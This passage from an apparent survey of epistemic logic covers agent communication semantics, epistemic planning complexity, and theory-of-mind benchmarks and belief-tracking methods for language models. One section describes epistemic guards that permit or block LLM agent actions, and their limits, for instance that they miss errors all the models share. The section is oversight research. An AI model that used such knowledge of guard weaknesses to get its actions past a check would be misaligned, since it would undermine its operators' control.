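With one agent, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is exactly as hard as in propositional logic. The problem is in *NP*, the class of problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The solution here is a model, and a small one is always enough because all the worlds the agent considers possible are linked to one another. With two agents, a formula may force us to examine long chains of worlds. With common knowledge, the chains can have any length, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

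These results concern the worst case. They also address a different problem from model checking, which takes the system as given. A set of requirements can be satisfiable in the logic even if no program could meet them on a particular network. The generals' requirements are an example, since it is easy to construct a model in which both attack.

### Messages defined by belief

In the examples so far, one designer can inspect every program. Agents that trade on an open network may come from different companies, so they need a common language. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling report in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (2003) that the predominant way to specify agents was to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to them. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, applied this idea to messages. Its standard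 defines each type of message by what the sender must believe and what effect it intends.

The basic type is *inform*. For agent i to inform agent j that φ, the standard requires:

- Precondition: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(B_j φ ∨ B_j ¬φ ∨ U_j φ ∨ U_j ¬φ)
- Intended effect: B_j φ

U_j φ means that j is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely than not. So the sender must believe φ, and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. If Anne believes that Sally is mistaken about the marble, she can't use *inform* to correct her. The standard has a separate act, *disconfirm*, for that. The effect is not guaranteed, because the receiver may decide not to believe the message.

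The first half of the precondition forbids lies and bluffs, but an outsider cannot tell whether an agent obeys it. If a seller's program informs a buyer that the seller's warehouse holds 1,000 oranges, the message log records what the program sent but not what it believed. In 1998 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge argued that an independent observer should be able to determine whether an agent complies with a communication standard, and that definitions based on mental states make this very difficult.

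Access to the code helps only if there is an agreed way to determine an agent's beliefs from it. Interpreted systems provide one for knowledge. *A process algebraic framework for multi-agent dynamic epistemic systems* (Aldini 2024) defines a modelling language in which an agent can send φ only if it knows φ, and the receiver then knows φ too. Since the model determines what each agent knows, there is nothing hidden to verify. But calculating this requires a model of the whole system, and competing companies are unlikely to share their programs. Knowledge is also too strict a condition for sincerity. If the seller's stock records are out of date, it can sincerely send a false message, which it believes but doesn't know.

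Munindar Singh, also in 1998, proposed defining messages by their public consequences instead. A message creates a *commitment* from the sender to the receiver, and everyone can work out that commitment from the message log. When the seller informs the buyer that φ, the seller becomes answerable for the truth of φ. In an example that Mascardi and colleagues use, a seller of oranges accepts any offer of at least 2 euros if it has enough stock. Under Singh's approach, its *accept* message commits it to shipping the oranges. An observer can check whether the oranges arrive without knowing what the seller believed or intended.

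An observer can detect a broken commitment only if the relevant facts are visible, and usually only after the damage is done. Commitments also don't distinguish a seller who lies from one with outdated records, since both are answerable for the same false statement. That difference matters to a buyer deciding whether to trust the seller again.

The seller's program must also decide what to say before it commits. Its designer can still require □(send φ → K_i φ) and check this using the company's own code and a model of the warehouse. Commitments therefore work better as rules between companies that can't inspect each other's programs, while conditions on knowledge work better inside a system that one designer controls.

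## Planning to change what others believe

Unlike a model checker, a planner looks for actions that would make a formula true. In *classical planning*, a situation is a list of true atoms, and an action adds atoms to the list or removes them. The goal concerns only such atoms, for example that a parcel is at home and wrapped.

*Epistemic planning* allows goals about what agents know and believe. An epistemic planning task, as Bolander defines it, consists of:

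- an initial epistemic model, in which we mark the worlds that may be actual as far as the planner knows,
- a finite set of actions, each of which is an event model with the events that may really happen marked,
- a goal formula, which can contain operators for knowledge and belief.

An action is *applicable* if, at every marked world, the precondition of at least one marked event is true. A solution is a sequence of actions, each applicable when it is performed, after which the goal is true at every marked world.

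### A plan for the parcel

A parcel is waiting at one of two post offices. Anne wants Bob to find out which, without Carol learning that he knows. Let p stand for "the parcel is at office 1", so that if p is false, it is at office 2. Write F for this formula:

(p ∧ B_b p) ∨ (¬p ∧ B_b ¬p)

Let F mean that Bob has a true belief about where the parcel is. Anne's goal is F ∧ ¬B_c F, which means that F holds but Carol does not believe it. Classical planning cannot express this goal, because its atoms describe the parcel and not what Carol believes about Bob. F has to refer to the parcel's actual location, because if the goal required only that Bob believe p or believe ¬p, a planner that could lie could achieve it by naming either office.

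At the start, nobody knows where the parcel is. The model has two worlds, one for each office, and all three agents have links between them. Anne has three actions:

- **Call.** Anne phones office 1, which truthfully tells her whether the parcel is there. Bob and Carol hear her question but not the answer. The two events have preconditions p and ¬p, and only Anne can tell them apart.
- **Text.** Anne secretly texts Bob the name of the office. The two marked events have preconditions B_a p and B_a ¬p, and Anne and Bob can tell them apart. Carol considers only *skip* possible, the event in which nothing happens.
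- **Whisper.** Anne whispers the name of the office to Bob in front of Carol. The events are the same as for the text, but without *skip*. Carol knows that one of them is happening but not which.

Only the call is applicable at first, since Anne can't pass on a belief she doesn't have. The call removes her links between the two worlds and leaves Bob's and Carol's in place. If she then sends the text, the model has four worlds:

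| World | Parcel | Anne's links lead to | Bob's links lead to | Carol's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, marked | office 1 | w₁ | w₁ | w₀, v₀ |
| v₁, marked | office 2 | v₁ | v₁ | w₀, v₀ |
| w₀ | office 1 | w₀ | w₀, v₀ | w₀, v₀ |
| v₀ | office 2 | v₀ | w₀, v₀ | w₀, v₀ |

F is true at w₁ and v₁. It is false at w₀ and v₀, the only worlds Carol considers possible. So the goal is true at both marked worlds, and "call, then text" is a solution.

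Two worlds are marked because Anne makes the plan before she phones. While planning, she doesn't know which office she will name, but she knows that she will know by the time she has to name it. Bolander distinguishes this *plan-time* uncertainty from *run-time* uncertainty, which remains when the agent acts. The model has no link for Anne between the two marked worlds, so her uncertainty about them is only plan-time.

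Whispering hides the parcel's location from Carol, but the plan fails because B_c F is true afterwards. After the call and the whisper, there are two worlds that only Carol cannot tell apart, and Bob has a true belief at both. The plan would have succeeded if Anne had only wanted to keep the location secret from Carol.

A goal about beliefs can also have unintended solutions. Suppose Anne wants Carol to believe that the parcel is at office 1. She calls, texts Bob, and then announces F publicly. The announcement deletes w₀ and v₀, so Carol has no accessible worlds left and vacuously believes everything, including p. A planner using the standard update would accept this as a solution. The modeller can rule it out by adding ¬B_c(p ∧ ¬p) to the goal, which requires Carol's beliefs to be consistent.

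If Anne also has to collect the parcel, the best plan has branches, because where she should go depends on the answer to her call. Bolander represents such a plan as a *policy*, which assigns actions to situations. An agent's policy must choose the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Anne therefore can't use the rule "if the parcel is at office 1, go there" until she has called.

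### Coordinating without an agreed plan

Agents who share a goal can agree on a joint plan in advance. In *implicit coordination*, they don't discuss how to reach the goal. Each agent works out what the others know and can do, and chooses actions that let the others continue toward it.

In an example from Bolander, a father phones an employee at office 1 and tells her that he wants to get his parcel. She adopts his goal as her own. She knows that the parcel is at office 2, and can reason as follows:

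1. If he goes to office 2 and picks up the parcel, he will reach the goal.
2. From his perspective, the parcel could be at either office, so he doesn't know that going to office 2 would work. In the model, his links from the actual world lead to both possibilities.
3. If she tells him where the parcel is, he will know that going to office 2 works.

So she tells him, although he never asked. A planner that considered only what she knows would stop at step 1 and leave him without the information he needs.

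This reasoning depends on her being right about what he believes. If she wrongly thought he knew where the parcel was, she would see no reason to tell him. It also doesn't always determine who should act. If employees at both offices heard his request, each might leave it to the other.

### Why no algorithm can solve every task

The *plan existence problem* is to decide whether a given planning task has a solution. In 2011, Bolander and Andersen proved that it is undecidable for epistemic planning, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every task. A planner can try all sequences of one action, then all those of two, and so on. This search will find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

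In classical planning, the search for a plan must end because n atoms allow only 2ⁿ situations. An epistemic model can keep growing, since many worlds can agree on the atoms and differ only in their links. Event models can therefore simulate a computing machine. The epistemic model serves as unlimited memory, each action carries out one step, and the goal is true when the machine halts. An algorithm that decides whether a plan exists could then also decide whether any given machine halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

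Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, shows that the problem is undecidable even when actions have no postconditions and their preconditions have modal depth at most 1. The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle that is also undecidable. We have several kinds of block, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. We can use each kind as often as we like, and have to lay blocks in a row so that the top and bottom rows read the same. Suppose block A has 0 on top and 01 below, and block B has 10 on top and 0 below. Then A followed by B is a match, because both rows read 010.

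Achilleos turns any such puzzle into a planning task. The epistemic model contains two chains of worlds, which spell out the top and bottom rows.

1. For each kind of block, there is an action that adds its symbols to the ends of the two chains. Both chains end in a small loop of worlds that serves as a supply of 0s and 1s. The event model contains a row of events, one for each new symbol, and the update copies a world from the loop for each event.
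2. Another action removes the loops, after which no more blocks can be added.
3. Two further actions remove a final 0 or a final 1 from both chains. If either chain doesn't end in that symbol, the action leaves a mark that no later action can erase.
4. The goal is true when both chains are empty and there is no such mark.

For the example, the plan is to add A, add B, remove the loops, and then remove 0, 1 and 0. In general, a plan exists exactly when the blocks have a match, so an algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would also solve the puzzle.

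With two or more agents, the result holds even if all links satisfy S5. With one agent who satisfies axiom 5, plan existence is decidable, because formulas over a fixed set of atoms can then distinguish only finitely many situations. There were four, for example, with one agent and one atom.

In classical planning, we can check a proposed plan in polynomial time by carrying out its actions one by one. In epistemic planning, this check is a case of model checking with event models. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik prove in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if all links satisfy S5. A short sequence of actions can produce a model with a separate group of worlds for every combination of truth values of a set of variables.

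### What restrictions cost

Plan existence becomes decidable if we restrict the actions, the agents or the planner's reasoning. The table uses the classes *k-EXPTIME*, which allow running times up to a tower of k exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for 2-EXPTIME.

| Restriction | Complexity of plan existence | What we can no longer express |
|---|---|---|
| No belief operators in preconditions or postconditions | In (n+1)-EXPTIME for a goal of depth n | Actions that require someone to have a belief |
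| No belief operators in preconditions, and no postconditions | PSPACE-complete | Also physical changes, such as moving Sally's marble |
| Only certain actions, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete | Anne's whisper, which Carol sees but can't hear |
| One agent, with axiom 5 | Decidable | Beliefs about other agents |
| The planner reasons only to depth b | (b+1)-EXPTIME-complete | Goals and plans that require deeper reasoning |

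The parcel plan illustrates the problem with the first restriction. To send the text, Anne must believe what she tells Bob. If we replace the precondition B_a p with p, and B_a ¬p with ¬p, the planner can skip the call and have Anne send Bob information she doesn't have.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) limits the planner's reasoning without restricting the actions. After each action, the algorithm reduces the model to a smallest model that satisfies the same formulas up to a given depth b. For example, if p is true everywhere along a chain of b links, the chain reduces to a single world with a loop, because only a formula of depth greater than b can express that the chain ends.

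Each action can use up some of the depth. If two models agree on formulas up to depth b, they are only guaranteed to agree up to depth b − d after an action whose preconditions and postconditions have depth at most d. In the parcel task, the goal has depth 2, the text has depth 1 and the call has depth 0, so a bound of 3 is enough. Every plan the algorithm finds is correct, and it finds one whenever the task has a solution within the bound. A planner can therefore start with a small bound and raise it as needed, but if no plan exists, it may keep raising the bound forever.

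### Describing actions without event models

Writing an event model for every action is laborious, so most planners use a more compact language. In mA*, for example, the modeller writes "act causes f" for an action that changes a fact, "act determines f" for one that reveals it to an agent, and "act announces f" for one that communicates it. mA* then translates these statements into event models. *E-PDDL* (2021) has the same three types of action, in a format based on PDDL, the usual language for classical planning. It doesn't let modellers supply their own event models, partly because one of its intended planners couldn't handle them.

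*The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) removes this limit with a language called EPDDL. A modeller defines types of action, such as "private announcement", in a library and then uses them to write particular actions. Each library determines a fragment of DEL, so one can specify which fragments a planner supports.

Another approach avoids epistemic models by treating formulas such as B_a B_b p as atoms and giving the task to a classical planner. The modeller then has to add rules that connect these atoms, since the planner would otherwise allow an agent to believe both p and ¬p. The formulas can't have "or" inside a belief operator, so we can't state that Carol believes the parcel is at office 1 or office 2 without believing it is at one in particular.

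Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, choose atoms that need fewer rules. TBA_i φ means that agent i has a true belief about φ, whether φ itself is true or false. MBA_i φ means that i has a "mere belief" about φ, one that isn't knowledge. Together they give four cases:

| | MBA_i φ is false | MBA_i φ is true |
|---|---|---|
| **TBA_i φ is true** | i observes whether φ is true | i's belief is true by luck |
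| **TBA_i φ is false** | i has no belief about φ | i's belief is false |

In the Sally–Anne story, let p mean that the marble is in the basket. Sally observes p while she is in the room. When she leaves, MBA_S p becomes true: she has a mere belief about p, which is true only by luck. When Anne moves the marble, p becomes false. Because Sally has a mere belief about p, TBA_S p also becomes false, which means her belief is false.

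The atoms can be nested once, as in TBA_M TBA_J p. This is enough to describe the chocolate task, where John secretly watches Mary move the chocolate. John still has a true belief about where the chocolate is, but Mary thinks his belief has become false, so she has a false belief about TBA_J p. The atoms are all logically independent if no operator applies directly to another operator for the same agent. Planning then reduces to classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete. Each fact requires only 13 atoms for two agents, and 381 for ten.

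Anne's goal F is easy to express in this language as TBA_b p. But agents acquire beliefs only by observing, so her text would have to count as Bob observing where the parcel is. Agents also never lose a belief without a new observation, and the language cannot express beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. However, Engesser and colleagues can represent false-belief tasks. Most of these tasks cannot be modelled in the known PSPACE fragments of DEL planning, because those fragments typically exclude actions that make agents less certain.

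### How well current planners work

Until recently, planners were hard to compare because many used their own languages. The first International Epistemic Planning Competition, held in Dublin in the summer of 2026, tested planners on problems written in EPDDL that the entrants had not seen. It ranked planners by how many problems they solved correctly, then by how many they could handle, and finally by time and memory. DEPTH, a planner based on DEL that uses estimates to guide its search, came second, according to LISV's announcement, *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*. Halim Djerroud developed DEPTH at LISV, a French laboratory.

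Such an estimate, or *heuristic*, predicts how many more actions it will take to reach the goal from a given situation, so that the planner can try promising situations first. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, train a neural network to make this prediction. Because epistemic models are graphs, the network is of a type that passes information along a graph's links. To get training data, their planner explores small problems and records how far each epistemic model is from the nearest one where the goal is true.

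They compared the trained network with breadth-first search, which tries shorter plans before longer ones, on 66 new problems from the same domains as the training data. Each problem had a ten-minute limit. The averages below cover the middle half of the results on problems that both methods solved.

| | Problems solved | Models examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 59 | 64 | 1.00 s |
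| Breadth-first search | 61 | 242 | 0.92 s |

The network cut the number of models examined by almost three quarters, but it saved no time because each prediction is slow. In a domain where few plans work and similar-looking problems need different solutions, it solved 8 of 12 problems, while breadth-first search solved 10. A network trained on two domains and tested more widely solved 64 of 75 problems, while the best of four older heuristics solved 62. Briglia and colleagues expect to make predictions faster by processing many models at once.

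## Nested beliefs in language-model agents

A *language model* is a neural network that produces text, and a language-model agent is a program that uses one to decide what to say or do. Researchers use ideas from epistemic logic to write test questions with provable answers, to track beliefs outside the model, to decide which actions an agent may take, and to train models to maintain beliefs about others. In the tests, the model has to work out what characters in a story believe. Once a model acts, we also have to ask what the model itself knows or believes.

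### Puzzles with provable answers

The Sally–Anne task and its variants appear in many published papers, so a model's training data may include the answers. *MindGames* (2023) avoided this by generating new problems in DEL and translating them into English. The logic determines the correct answer to each problem, so nobody has to label the problems by hand.

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, use puzzles of the muddy-children type to test whether models work through a problem or match it to a familiar one. They generated 1,400 puzzles with ten agents each, and the model plays one of them. Its prompt contains a public announcement such as "at least 8 of you are muddy", the agents it can see, and everyone's answers in earlier rounds. The model has to say whether it is muddy itself, in the first round where it has enough information to tell.

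Some of the puzzles use well-known stories, and others use new ones, such as one about gymnasts who know which of the others reached the final. In the symmetric puzzles every agent sees all the others, while in the asymmetric ones a random table determines who sees whom.

In the symmetric puzzles, if the announcement is "at least q" and k agents are muddy, the muddy agents know whether they are muddy in round k − q + 1, and the clean ones know a round later. The asymmetric puzzles have no such simple formula, so a program finds the answers by eliminating possible worlds round by round.

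A case with three children illustrates the difference. Their father announces that at least two are muddy, and in fact all three are. If each child sees the other two, they all know in round 2 that they are muddy. Now suppose that Anne and Bob see only each other, and Carol sees nobody. If Bob were clean, Anne would know at once that she and Carol were muddy. So when Anne answers in round 1 that she doesn't know, everyone learns that Bob is muddy. Everyone learns from Bob's answer in the same way that Anne is muddy, but Carol never finds out whether she is muddy herself.

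The table gives each model's score, which averages how well it identified the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always answered "yes" would get about 0.38 on the asymmetric puzzles.

| Model | Symmetric, known story | Symmetric, new story | Asymmetric, known story | Asymmetric, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
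| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference to the models' scores on the symmetric puzzles, so they weren't just recalling text. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognise a familiar structure and apply its solution, but struggle when no familiar solution fits. That may be right, but the asymmetric puzzles also require much more work, and a model that reasoned correctly but lost track halfway would score similarly. Some low scores may also come from models answering "I don't know", which the prompt allows but is never correct in the rounds tested.

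Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored close to 50% even on the symmetric muddy children puzzle, and Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The prompt requires the answer before the explanation, which disadvantages any model that doesn't reason before it answers.

### When a deeply nested question is easy

Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and each knows that the others saw it. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is? The question has a modal depth of four because it nests four beliefs, but anyone who remembers where the cake went can answer it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that modal depth is a poor measure of how much reasoning a question requires.

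Their alternative is *effective order*. We break the question into its shorter versions, starting with "Where does Amy think the cake is?" and "Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is?". For each version, we find the latest event that settles the answer. The effective order is the number of different events we find. For the cake question it is 1, because the same move settles all four versions.

In the chocolate task, John secretly watches through the window as Mary moves the chocolate from the drawer to the box. Mary thinks John still believes it is in the drawer, because the last event she thinks he saw was his own putting it there. Her own belief about where it is comes from the move. The two beliefs depend on two different events, so the effective order is 2. If John had stayed in the room, both would depend on the move and the effective order would be 1.

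A question has *full* effective order if every added belief brings in a different event. You et al. checked the most deeply nested questions in three older benchmarks and found that few had full effective order.

| Benchmark | Nested beliefs | Mean effective order | Questions with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

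Hi-ToM has another shortcut. For 85% of its fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real location. A model can therefore score high on fourth-order questions while following only part of the chain of beliefs.

### The HOPTOM results

To build their own benchmark, HOPTOM, You and colleagues first decided who would see what, then wrote the stories. HOPTOM has 1,000 questions with full effective order, covering one to five nested beliefs, and 800 control questions, most of which require fewer events to answer. In September 2026 they asked four models to answer these questions without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage correct on the questions with full effective order.

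| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

The slight rise at fifth order for two models may be an artefact. In these stories, the innermost belief usually dates from one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right.

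The fall to 20.0% occurred when models answered quickly, without step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt asked for such reasoning, the average at fourth order was 39.3% on the half of the benchmark written as prose. With extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, the averages were 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth, so models still got about four in ten of these questions wrong.

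The answer format also affects scores. When You and colleagues turned 900 of the questions into multiple choice with seven options, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, GPT-6 Sol hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. Because options let a model eliminate wrong answers, You and colleagues treat the open-ended scores as the main result. But Claude's 58-point gain suggests that its open-ended score may not be the limit of what it can work out.

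Twenty people also answered questions about three of the stories. They got 58.3% of the first-order questions right, 31.7% of the second-order, 58.3% of the third-order, 6.7% of the fourth-order and 11.7% of the fifth-order. They scored 41.7% on the fourth-order controls, so the shortcuts helped them a great deal. The participants couldn't reread the stories, while the models had access to the text, so we can't use these scores to rank people against models. The scores do suggest that people find these questions very hard to answer from memory.

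To see where the errors come from, You and colleagues looked inside two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. The researchers then blocked the models' access to one paragraph of the story at a time. For these errors, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that answered the shorter question, so the models had found relevant evidence, but for the wrong chain of people.

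### Tracking beliefs outside the model

If a model tends to lose its place in the chain, we can give that part of the work to a program. You and colleagues do this with a method called HOPTRACE. The model reads the story once and writes a record of each event, which states where the object is, whose own belief changes, who had access to the event, and who knew about whose access. For the chocolate task, the records are roughly:

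1. Drawer. John and Mary both see this, and each knows that the other does.
2. Box. Mary sees this. John sees it too and sees Mary, but she doesn't see him.

To find where Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is, the program searches backwards for the latest event that Mary saw and believes John saw. Record 2 doesn't qualify, because John was aware of Mary but Mary wasn't aware of John. Record 1 does, so the answer is "drawer". For the reverse question, where John thinks Mary thinks it is, record 2 qualifies and the answer is "box". The program handles longer chains of belief in the same way, and it uses the same records for every question about the story.

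On the 500 prose questions with full effective order, the four models averaged 76.6% with HOPTRACE and about 55% with step-by-step prompting or either of two more elaborate methods. The gain was largest for long chains. HOPTRACE reached 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth, compared with 48.3% and 42.5% for the best alternatives. At second order it did no better than the best alternative. With extended thinking, HOPTRACE raised fourth-order accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2%.

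The records need to include who knew about whom. In an experiment by You and colleagues, accuracy fell by 23.5 points when they replaced this information with a plain list of observers, because such a list doesn't show whether John watched secretly or openly.

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RecToM, one of the two elaborate methods, which is built around *recursive perspectives*. To find where Alice thinks Bob thinks an object is, RecToM first constructs the story as Alice believes it happened, leaving out what she couldn't observe and carrying her earlier beliefs forward. It then constructs Bob's perspective from within Alice's. This reduces the nested question to a plain one about where the object is in the final perspective.

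Lei and colleagues show that belief defined this way satisfies KD45. Axioms 4 and 5 hold because constructing Alice's perspective from inside Alice's perspective gives the same perspective. But each perspective makes every fact either true or false, since any fact it doesn't list counts as false. The definition therefore works like an epistemic model in which every agent considers exactly one world possible. It can represent Sally's mistake about the marble, but not Bob's lack of an opinion about the coin.

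RecToM scored 100% on 400 Hi-ToM questions with GPT-5.4 and with Qwen3.5, but averaged only 54.9% when You and colleagues ran it on HOPTOM. Hi-ToM's low effective order probably explains part of the gap. Differences in set-up must also explain some of it, because RecToM scored only 72.0% when You and colleagues ran it on Hi-ToM. They also found that 138 of Hi-ToM's 600 questions appear in two copies with different official answers.

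*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) trains a small network to learn who saw which event, using only the answers to first-order questions. A program then evaluates questions with up to four nested beliefs by following the learned belief links several times, as in the truth clause for B_a, so these questions require no further training.

### A verifier trained on logic

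DEL can also help a model that tracks beliefs itself. In *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a small language model writes out how a nested belief changes after each sentence of the story, and a second model, the verifier, scores each step.

To train the verifier, Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 problems and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. A DEL simulator computed the true belief after every step, which gave each step a correct label without human work. For each new question, the small model writes up to 1,024 solutions, and the method picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total score.

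On Hi-ToM, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 47.4% to 81.0%, and that of Qwen3-4B from 75.1% to 84.5%. Taking the most common answer didn't help, so the gain comes from the verifier. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because they use whichever of four scoring rules worked best. The verifier also improved most results on human-written false-belief stories, although Qwen3-0.6B got slightly worse on the false-belief items.

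HOPTRACE runs its program on every question, whereas DEL-ToM uses the logic only to produce training labels. DEL-ToM's answers are therefore not guaranteed to be correct, even if the model interprets the story without error.

### Permitting or refusing an action

An agent that sends messages or runs tools can do damage if it acts on something it doesn't know. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an *epistemic guard*. The language model can only suggest an action, and a separate program permits the action if a stated knowledge condition is true in an exact record of the situation.

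In one example, each of three agents starts with one secret, and two agents who call each other exchange all the secrets they have. The model outputs a call from agent a to agent b, on the condition that a doesn't yet know b's secret. The condition is true, so the guard permits the call and updates the record. If the model outputs the same call again, the guard blocks it because a now knows the secret.

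An agent's knowledge here depends on what it has learned in its calls, not just on whom it has called. If c talks to b before calling a, a learns more than if c had talked to nobody, even though a's list of calls is the same in both cases.

Nasiri and colleagues prove two main results about the guard:

- **Confidence makes no difference.** They let each agent assign probabilities to the call histories it can't rule out, and define knowledge as probability 1. As long as every such history has a positive probability, this agrees with the usual truth clause for K_a. Changing the probabilities then never changes the guard's decision, so an agent that is 99.9% sure still doesn't pass.
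- **Some conditions are decidable.** There are infinitely many possible call histories, so it isn't obvious that a program can always check a condition. For this system of calls, one can if no knowledge operator stands inside another.

The second result covers "a knows that b has learned c's secret", but not "a knows that b knows that c has learned d's secret". The proof would therefore not cover a guard for the bit transmission problem, where the sender stops once K_S K_R(bit) is true. It also would not cover conditions with probability thresholds, free-form messages or ordinary tool use. Nasiri and colleagues present the guard only as a design and report no implementation or experiments.

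In *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026) built a guard for a simpler problem without nested beliefs. Three language models read a report about a software vulnerability and fill in the same form. If they disagree about a field, or all leave it unknown, the system treats every possible value as open. The guard permits an action only if the company's policy requires that action however the open fields are filled in. In epistemic terms, the shared record must be enough to know which action the policy requires.

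In one case, two models reported that an exploit was confirmed, and the third found no evidence either way. A majority vote would have recorded "confirmed" and triggered an immediate patch, but the guard did not act because values other than "confirmed" would have led to different actions.

Shan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 36 cases, of which 12 called for no decision. Their guard acted on none of those 12, and majority voting acted on one. But the guard decided only 17 of the other 24 cases, while voting decided 20. A difference of one wrong action is very little evidence that the guard is safer. The guard also treats any value all three models agree on as correct, so it does not protect against mistakes they share.

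### Training a model to maintain beliefs about others

A negotiator who can tell that the other side is desperate to sell will make a lower offer. *EpiAgent* (2026) trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to make and use such inferences. The model plays a bargaining game and simplified poker against copies of itself. Each player has a hidden persona that affects how it bargains or bets.

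At every turn, the model first guesses the other player's persona and then chooses an action in light of the guess. Training alternates between the two steps:

1. To improve the guesses, the method rewards a guess if it made the other player's next move easier to predict. The model itself supplies the prediction, and nobody has to reveal the true persona.
2. To improve the actions, the method rewards success in the game.

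The trained model earned a higher reward on average than agents that relied on prompting alone, and higher than one trained on game rewards without the separate guessing step. It also did better than a version that guessed personas but was not trained to guess. That version's average reward was 0.204 in bargaining and 0.031 in poker, compared with 0.321 and 0.091 for the full method.

A further test replaced the model's guesses while it played. The table gives the average rewards of the player in the first role.

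| Belief about the other player's persona | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| The model's own guess | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| The true persona | 0.197 | 0.232 |

This is good evidence that the beliefs affect what the model does, because nothing else changed. It is less clear whether the method works against unfamiliar players, because all the opponents used the same underlying model. The reward also can't distinguish between two personas that lead to the same moves.

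A hidden persona plays much the same role as a type in Harsanyi's sense, but EpiAgent includes only first-order beliefs about it. The model guesses what kind of player it faces, but not what that player believes about the model. Bluffing in poker depends on such higher-order beliefs, which *EpiAgent* leaves to future work.

### From free text to a formal state

Every method that uses a program to do the reasoning depends on a correct description of who saw what. You et al. measured how much this matters on 90 questions. HOPTRACE answered 73.1% correctly with the records the models wrote and 100% with correct records. The perfect score is expected, because the benchmark and the program use the same rule to decide which event settles a belief, but it shows that all the errors in the first case came from the models' records.

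HOPTRACE helps much less when the translator is weaker. Across the whole benchmark, it raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 33.2% to 67.7%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 25.3% to 38.7%. Qwen's records often left out that one person had seen another, or that someone appeared to have seen an event but had not. Lei and colleagues found that, in dialogues, models sometimes treated a person who joined late as having heard the whole conversation.

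A consistency check catches only some of these errors. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), three agents delivered supplies to the districts of a simulated city. A program translated each agent's stated beliefs into logic, and a solver looked for contradictions, which the agent then had up to three attempts to fix. This prevented some mistakes, but vague wording made it less useful. A solver also can't catch a description that is consistent but wrong, such as one in which Mary knows that John is at the window.

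Some stories leave out a rule needed to work out what the characters believe. In an example that Wu and colleagues include in their prompt, Liam publicly claims that the celery is in the white bathtub. Under their instructions, a public claim can change first- and second-order beliefs but not deeper ones, so Owen's belief about what Liam thinks Chloe thinks stays the same. In DEL, a public announcement that everyone is known to trust changes beliefs at every level. A program can compute an answer under either rule, but the story doesn't specify which one applies, so the answer is provable only once someone has chosen a rule.

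Part of the task is easier with software agents, because a message log can record exactly which agent received which message. But the log doesn't show how an agent interpreted a message.

### What it means to say that a model believes something

An interpreted system ascribes knowledge to an agent from outside, based on the agent's local state. If we count the prompt as part of a language model's local state, a model with a HOPTOM story in its prompt knows the answer to every question about the story, including the questions it answers incorrectly. This notion of knowledge suits a guard, which has to establish what an agent's information supports, but it doesn't predict what the agent will say.

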